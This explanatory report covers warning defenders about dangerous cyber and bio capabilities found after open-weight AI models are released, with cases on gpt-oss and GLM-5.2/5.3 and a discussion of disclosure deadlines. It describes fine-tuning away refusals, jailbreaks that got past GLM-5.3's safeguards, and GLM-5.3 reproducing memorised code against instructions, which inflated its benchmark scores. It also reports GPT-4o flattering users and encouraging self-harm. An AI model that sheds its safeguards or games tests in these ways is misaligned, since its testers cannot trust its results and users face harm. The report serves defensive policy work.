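# Warning Governments and Defenders When a Dangerous Capability Is Found in Released AI Weights

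## Why released weights need warnings instead of recalls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models on their own servers and sell access to these closed-weight models. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish their weights, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have done the same with some of their models. Open weights let researchers study a model's internals, let a hospital run it without sending patient records elsewhere, and make users less dependent on a few suppliers.

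Someone may discover that a model has a dangerous capability after its weights have been published. A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help a person cause serious harm, for example by building cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nobody can recall the published copies, but people who could limit the damage may still have time to prepare if they are told. A capability warning is a private or public notice that tells them. People who work on the problem disagree about who should be warned first and how much the warning should reveal.

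### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still act after launch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the usual measures: updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring for patterns of misuse, or shutting the system down. In September 2026, news emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known about the misuse.

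A corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and people who want the dangerous version have the least reason to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published a few months later, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

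Withdrawing released weights has a small effect. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the government body that tests advanced models), notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. The largest models also take a lot of hardware and skill to run, so removing one from popular hosting services puts it out of reach of many casual users. Removal does much less to stop a well-funded group that already has the file. Licence terms are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

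There is little dispute, even among companies that favour open weights, that released weights cannot be recalled. Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly warned business customers that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once the weights are out, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and prescribes "ecosystem-level responses" for a model that moves into the red zone after release, because the release cannot be undone. The most obvious such response is to warn people.

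### How a capability surfaces later

The weights in a downloaded file stay the same, but what people can get the model to do changes. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's capabilities through prompts, tools, computing power and further training. All four can improve long after the developer has finished testing.

The amount of computing matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, notes that such models often become more capable when the user uses more computing at run time. A program that lets a model keep notes, delegate subtasks and operate specialist software can also help it complete jobs it would otherwise leave unfinished, and anyone can write one next year for weights published this year.

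Further training changes the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which found that additional training rarely deletes an ability. The training typically adds a thin wrapper over the ability, and a little more training on a relevant task brings it back. Outsiders can also try to add what the developer left out. A footnote in NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report from the US telecommunications agency, quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This shows that the developer's choice of content did little to limit what others could later train the model on, though it is not evidence of harm.

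A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result. Tse and colleagues stress that ordinary users then need only download it.

Retraining a model to do harm is more difficult if it never learned the harmful material. UK AI Security Institute researchers, with partners at EleutherAI and Oxford, found that removing such material before training made models resist malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. But a user can still give the model the missing information at run time, so clean test results before release are only weak evidence of safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

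### The gpt-oss study: estimating the worst case in advance

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what a determined person could make it do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but not the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. Taking that role, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence.

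They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three competing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could otherwise get. OpenAI had placed o3 below that threshold.

The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of the four internal tests, by a single point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5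 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Further training helped less with cyber tasks. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose only within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On emulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Having several copies of a model answer the biology questions and taking the most common answer did not raise scores either, so more computing at run time does not automatically improve ability.

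The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, to be small. They probably overestimated this risk, because they did not give the rival open models the same hostile training and so understated what those models could do.

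The estimate of the most gpt-oss could do is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete, their tools were basic, and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the cyber failures they saw were general, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. These look like weaknesses that better surrounding software might later fix, at no cost to anyone who already has the weights. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little capability, could bring open models to High without any one release looking alarming. The study is therefore good evidence of what gpt-oss could do with mid-2025 methods, but weaker evidence of what it could do with later ones.

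### How a dangerous capability differs from a software flaw

The closest existing practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells those who can fix it privately, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on 66 expert interviews, adapts this practice to AI. The analogy is useful but imperfect in three ways.

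No vendor can patch the capability out of copied models. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but the owner of an unpatched computer is normally the potential victim and wants the fix, whereas the owner of a copied model may be the attacker. Any fix has to be made in the software that the model could break into or at the company that would receive an attacker's order for DNA.

A warning also has to reach people who don't use the model. A browser maker knows roughly who runs its browser and can push an update to them. But an engineer at a water utility may never have heard of the model that makes the utility easier to attack, and no customer list connects the two. Whoever sends the warning must first work out who is exposed, which could be a hospital network for one capability and a vaccine agency for another.

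Unlike a browser flaw, which is of no use to the browser's owner, a dangerous capability in a model can also help defenders. A model that finds unknown flaws for an attacker also finds them for the software's maintainer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its analysis for an attack. A warning about such a model can therefore also alert defenders to a useful tool. Defenders remain at a disadvantage, though, because they have to close every way in while an attacker needs only one, and *Coordinated Disclosure* acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities have no defensive use.

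### Who finds, and who could act

Before a model is released, whoever finds a dangerous capability is usually the developer, a testing group it has hired or a government institute. After release, it can be anyone with enough hardware, including a rival company or a university group. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard spent a week bypassing the safeguards on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 until it produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard says it alerted Moonshot, and it had heard nothing back by the time of the CBS News report. Bypassing safeguards is not quite the same as discovering a new ability, but in either case an outside finder would naturally contact the developer first, and the developer may not answer and could not recall the model anyway.

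A defender is anyone able to reduce the harm. *Coordinated Disclosure* sets out what each might do with a report. Several of its entries lapse once weights are public, such as restricting access to the model, delaying its launch or guarding the weights against theft. The measures that survive, together with those that UK AI Security Institute researchers and Tse and colleagues name for developers and hosting platforms, look like this:

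| Recipient | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| The developer | Halt downloads, publish a safer successor, lend staff who know the model |
| Hosting platforms and computing providers | Check who is downloading, refuse to host or run the model |
| Government testers, such as UK AISI | Repeat the finding, test similar models for the same ability |
| Security agencies, such as CISA, which assists US operators of networks and infrastructure | Work out which systems are at risk, press operators to harden them |
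| Software maintainers and security firms | Run the model on their own code and patch what it finds |
| DNA synthesis companies | Improve the screening of orders |
| Health agencies | Start work on vaccines and other countermeasures |
| Other governments | Alert their own defenders |

Most of these defenses take time. According to *Coordinated Disclosure*, defenders can finish before attackers begin only if at least one of two conditions holds: malicious actors do not yet know that the capability is available, or they know but have no access to a model that has it. Publishing the weights rules out the second condition. Defenders then depend on malicious actors not knowing about the capability, and a warning makes those actors more likely to find out.

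### Three levels of content

How much it uses up depends on what the warning contains. The lowest level is only the fact that the model has the capability. The next level is strength, meaning how reliably the model performs the task, at what cost, for which users, and compared with which other tools. The third level is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools or training that bring the capability out.

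Knowing only that a capability exists lets an agency start asking questions and lets a maintainer bring forward work that was already due. To set priorities, defenders also need to know how strong the capability is. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% success on the professional hacking set. They thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system. The estimate should therefore concern a maintainer of open-source software more than an operator of a monitored network, and both can use it without knowing how to elicit the capability.

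Details of how a capability was elicited let a second laboratory check the claim, and without them a recipient largely has to take the finder's word. They are also the part of a report that an attacker can use directly. Wallace and colleagues fully reported what they found and how strong it was, but they only outlined their training method and did not release the modified weights. They judged that the value of openness outweighed the small help an outline would give adversaries.

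A warning at one level can reveal information from another. Readers who learn that a model reached some score after a weekend of extra training on rented hardware learn how strong the capability is, but also which method to try. A skilled attacker who learns only that the capability exists still learns that it is worth searching for, though with a popular open-weight model the attacker may already have looked.

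## What was disclosed about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and a much stronger successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Z.ai published no cyber results with GLM-5.2, so outsiders had to assess its cyber capabilities after the weights were already public. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai raised the issue of cyber capabilities itself and held back the weights for about two weeks. Outsiders then spent two months checking and extending what Z.ai had reported.

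Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name many reports still use. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. The assessment is by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models within the standards agency NIST. A company valued so far above its revenue benefits from evidence that its models are powerful, including warnings about what they can do.

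### GLM-5.2: testing after release

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had run security evaluations of the model. Security researchers worried that advanced hacking ability was becoming much cheaper. According to Axios, the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long tasks and cost roughly half as much to run.

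CAISI (2026) completed its own assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the release. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's servers, so they didn't need Z.ai's permission or help.

The most informative of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and later testers of GLM-5.3 also used. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones reached, with 16 milestones ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected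 organisations, 57.2%. On 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

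GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it built attacks without being told of any malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the grades don't show whether the model would help anyone make a biological weapon. CAISI did not test any copy with the safeguards removed.

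CAISI published its scores, hardware and settings but kept its malicious requests and biology questions private. Its report mentions no advance notice to Z.ai or to software makers. A private notice to software makers could have added little, since the browser flaws in the test already had patches. The new information was the strength of a freely available model, which matters to anyone slow to install those patches.

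GLM-5.2 also helped defenders that month. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen.

### What Z.ai knew before it released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and let selected partners use it but kept the weights private. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai said that as it scaled up post-training, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

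Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks grew further than its designers intended.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can examine code and confirm that a flaw is real, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4%. In Z.ai's timed test of 869 attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours and GLM-5.2 completed 39. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than GLM-5.3 on CyberGym (83.8%) but much higher on ExploitBench (78.0%), and it completed 247 of the timed tasks. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody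 had independently verified the results when Z.ai announced them.

CAISI's July assessment measured what GLM-5.2 could do as released, which was considerably less than what it could do with further training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model and more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building attacks. By August, GLM-5.2's weights had been publicly available for two months, so a well-funded group could in principle have attempted the same thing, though few could have matched Z.ai's effort, which needed so many practice environments that the company used AI agents to build them.

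Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and others were in widely used VMware and Apache software. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities to find them, and with Chinese security firms and laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

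News reports disagree about how serious the flaws were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) described 1,097 of them as medium-to-high severity, and the report on Z.ai's academic and industry partners used nearly the same wording. Axios described more than 1,000 as critical and high. Software maintainers can often leave a medium flaw until the next routine update, but usually not a critical one. The total also doesn't show how many flaws had patches before the weights came out. Such counts need careful checking. The CyberGym paper, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), reported 759 crashes, but human examination confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them.

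### The two-week delay

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model for defensive work.

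Most of these controls work only while Z.ai runs the model, and Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use it once the weights were public. The company argued for releasing it anyway because defenders, including small security teams and volunteer maintainers who cannot get into a restricted programme such as Anthropic's, also need open tools.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework together with Z.ai, so he is well informed but not a neutral observer. Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page in a post on 17 August. He warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate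 the threat landscape".

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while it was still delaying the release of the 753-billion-parameter model's weights. Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic showed that the smaller model could also build a serious attack.

Only Z.ai's testing partners appear to have heard about either model's cyber ability before the public did. The partners named in the coverage are all Chinese, while US companies make much of the affected software, including Windows, macOS and Android. Everyone else had two weeks' notice between the announcement and the release. That was long enough for an organisation to install patches it already had, but probably too short for a maintainer to fix a long list of newly reported flaws.

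### September: CAISI and Anthropic

Z.ai released the full weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, and the model's Hugging Face page later showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, roughly three weeks after the release and faster than it had for GLM-5.2. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, higher than Z.ai's own figure. CAISI, which had no reason to favour a Chinese developer, therefore confirmed Z.ai's main claim.

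On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted five months earlier because it could build complete attacks on its own. The comparison counted only complete attacks on ExploitBench, a stricter measure than the share of milestones reached. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

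Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. These results are more worrying than the ExploitBench scores because the model did not start with a known flaw and its patch. But skilled people were working with it, so the session is better evidence of what an expert could do with the model than of what a novice could do.

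In a separate test, researchers gave the smaller Flash model public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. It combined the two into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. These may be the most useful figures Anthropic published for defenders, because they suggest that an attacker no longer needs much money or time to exploit a flaw once it is public, which leaves network operators less time to install the patch.

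Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also showed that they could weaken the refusals in the model's weights while leaving most of its ordinary ability intact.

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed-weight models that compete with cheaper open ones, and its restricted-access programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, looks wiser if open release is dangerous. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview also made the gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's models look small, because Mythos Preview was five months old and the newer Mythos 5 had scored far above GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own table. Anthropic had a fair reason to choose Mythos Preview, since it was the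 model the company had judged too risky to release widely. Anthropic also acknowledges in the post that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. CAISI's results support the claim that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks, but the claim that Claude's safeguards withstood the same attacks comes only from Anthropic.

### October: Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 in late October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none. In the successful runs, it broke into one application, used it to reach internal services, and coordinated work across several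 machines.

It was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study of August 2025, no open model had scored above zero on emulated networks without hints. The two tests used different networks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the change in a year is still striking. Closed models remained well ahead, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* gives their results as 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate assessments.

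Irregular also found that memorized code may have inflated some of the high scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular expressly forbade it. Tests that use well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on private code it has never seen. This weakens the evidence from benchmarks such as CyberGym, but memorization does much less to explain the unreported flaws that Anthropic's researchers found.

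Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times. The nearest thing to a reply came in August, when Z.ai conceded that it would lose control of the weights and argued that defenders would benefit from having them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had meanwhile come close to publishing a false reassurance about GLM-5.3. On 2 October it reported that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the same way, and the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, reports that the score was low because GLM-5.3 had never submitted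 its work to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks.

The institute changed three settings that govern how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. It published the corrected result on 30 October. The results from Z.ai, CAISI and the institute are now close enough to suggest that all three were measuring the same thing:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts per flaw with GLM-5.3 |
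|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Three, pooling what they achieved |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | Three, counting the best |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One |

An independent tester's score can be far too high or far too low. Here the institute noticed its mistake because Z.ai had already published a much higher score and others had reported that the model was good at building attacks. If nobody had flagged the model, a tester might have believed the low score and moved on, which the institute itself warned against.

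Under the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each. The institute ran V8 without the other protections of a real browser, so taking over V8 in the test is not the same as taking over a computer. It also could not tell whether the model had worked out its attacks or learned them from published material about these flaws.

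The institute explained in more detail than the other testers how defenders could use such results. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity, whether attackers are known to be exploiting them, and how likely exploitation is. The institute proposed adding what a particular AI model has managed to do with each flaw. A team would first check which weakness the model's attack actually used, then whether its organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether the patch is installed. A low score would not be a reason to delay a fix. The institute has not yet tested whether this method helps teams make better choices about what to fix first.

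## The case for telling those who can fix things first

Most defenders learned what GLM-5.3 could do from a public announcement that attackers could also read. Many people in computer security would first privately tell those able to reduce the harm, give them a fixed period to work, and then publish whether or not they had finished.

People who favor telling maintainers first do so mainly because of timing. An attacker can use new information within hours, while a maintainer has to understand the problem, write a fix, test it and get it onto other people's machines. If both find out at the same moment, the attacker has a head start, which private notice reduces. The promise to publish later also matters, because a company that can keep a problem quiet forever has little reason to spend money on it, and customers who never hear about it can't protect themselves.

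Supporters can point to decades of experience with software flaws. An Aspen Digital paper by four Comcast employees describes the early years, when researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, companies sometimes denied them, and users suffered the consequences. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, set up in the late 1980s, helped replace this with an orderly practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster. EU law now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

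*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes the same sequence for AI. Finders would report to a coordinator, which would pass the noteworthy reports to defenders and give them as much time as possible before the public found out. The proposal is persuasive where someone can fix the problem, but it is harder to apply when the problem is a general ability of a model that anyone can download.

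### Reporting a flaw and reporting an ability

The process begins with a report that lets someone else reproduce the problem. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in a wireless driver, whoever ran the model can report it to the driver's maker just as if a person had found it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes how the company reports flaws that its own models find. A human researcher generally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it, the report states that AI found it, and Anthropic includes a possible patch where it can.

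An ability is harder to report than a software flaw. An attacker either can or can't get in through a particular flaw, but Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states. A capability report is a claim about how often a model succeeds under particular settings, and the corrected GLM-5.3 result from Japan's AI Safety Institute showed how much those settings matter. A useful report would have to include the settings, the number of attempts and the cost. A second tester would also want the elicitation method, which is a good reason to keep the first notice private.

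A finder who doesn't know whom to contact, or whose messages go unanswered, can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which checks the report and decides whether to help. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and starts planning publication. The finder agrees that CERT/CC has the final say over the coordination, but still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

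A coordinator could be even more useful for dangerous capabilities than for software flaws, because the finder may compete with the model's developer. Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3 would have been easier to trust if a neutral body had repeated its tests before publication. That body would need expensive hardware and people who know how to test models, and a coordinator for software flaws may have neither. *Coordinated Disclosure* proposes that the US Congress give the job to a government body.

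CERT/CC's rules for vendors that don't reply would also carry over. It tries to alert the companies that build on the vendor's product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. Under those rules, a developer that didn't reply, as Mindgard reported of Moonshot, could not hold up a warning.

### The people who hear before the public

The vendor is the most important party to warn about an ordinary flaw, because only the vendor can change the product. When the problem is a capability in released weights, no vendor can make that kind of fix.

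However, CERT/CC already tells people other than the vendor. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it generally shares information before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution. This often includes vendors whose products are not vulnerable, and can include critical infrastructure sites that CERT/CC believes are at risk. A capability warning could follow the same rule without giving the vendor the central role.

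During the embargo, the vendor prepares a patch and, where possible, gives it privately to companies further down the supply chain. An embargo works only while few people know the secret and few can discover it. An attacker looking for an unknown browser flaw may have to search millions of lines of code, but someone who suspects that an open-weight model is good at hacking can download it and test it, as two companies did within days of GLM-5.2's release.

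An ability that is hard to bring out would stay secret longer. If a few ordinary prompts reveal it, an embargo may protect defenders for only a few days. If revealing it took a skilled team and a large computing budget, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, outsiders might not find it for months. The finder will usually know how hard the ability was to reveal and could set the length of the embargo accordingly.

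### Deadlines are getting shorter

CERT/CC (2000) introduced its 45-day deadline in October of that year and still uses it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met that deadline, the team used to wait 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. Natalie Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would now publish on day 90 regardless. The details of a flaw patched on day 47 used to come out on day 77 and will now come out on day 90, but if the vendor takes the full 90 days, its users lose the extra month.

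Project Zero plans to shorten the period further, and Anthropic is cutting its own 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from January 2027. The current and announced terms are:

| Organisation | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to be shorter | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard must change |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years |
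| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | 14 more days if a fix is under way; 7 if attackers already use the flaw |

Silvanovich blames AI for the change. Several people, including malicious ones, are now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. She also considers zero days a reasonable estimate of how long attackers take to work out a flaw from its patch. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic gave similar reasons and said it was seeing more cases of separate parties finding the same flaw.

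This weakens the case for a long embargo on disclosing a capability. The models that make a warning necessary also make it harder to keep the underlying flaws secret. Defenders may need more time because there are more flaws to fix, but they can count on less time before those flaws become known.

Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told ITPro that software maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up". These objections are strongest for volunteer projects, which can't hire more people when the number of reports rises. Project Zero's gradual timetable answers some of the objections, but it assumes that vendors will find ways to work much faster by 2028.

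One advantage of a fixed deadline for capabilities is that the embargo ends without anyone having to decide whether the problem is fixed. Project Zero used to spend a lot of time arguing with vendors about whether they had really fixed a flaw, but the answer no longer affects when it publishes. Nobody could say when a capability in released weights had been "fixed", so an embargo that waited for a fix might never end.

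Anthropic thinks serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich of Project Zero disagrees, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Her argument suggests that the deadline for a capability should depend more on how hard it is to elicit than on how severe it is. Severity should still influence how many people the finder contacts and how urgently.

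One clause in Anthropic's policy comes close to covering capabilities. If a finding reflects a pattern across many software projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before publishing it. The clause sets no separate deadline. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November, so waiting until every maintainer was ready could take a very long time.

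### Identifiers and public advisories

Before publication, the flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The number lets a software company, a hospital and a scanning tool refer to the same flaw. Some vendors can issue the numbers themselves, and CERT/CC does so when no affected vendor can. The US National Vulnerability Database then publishes an entry.

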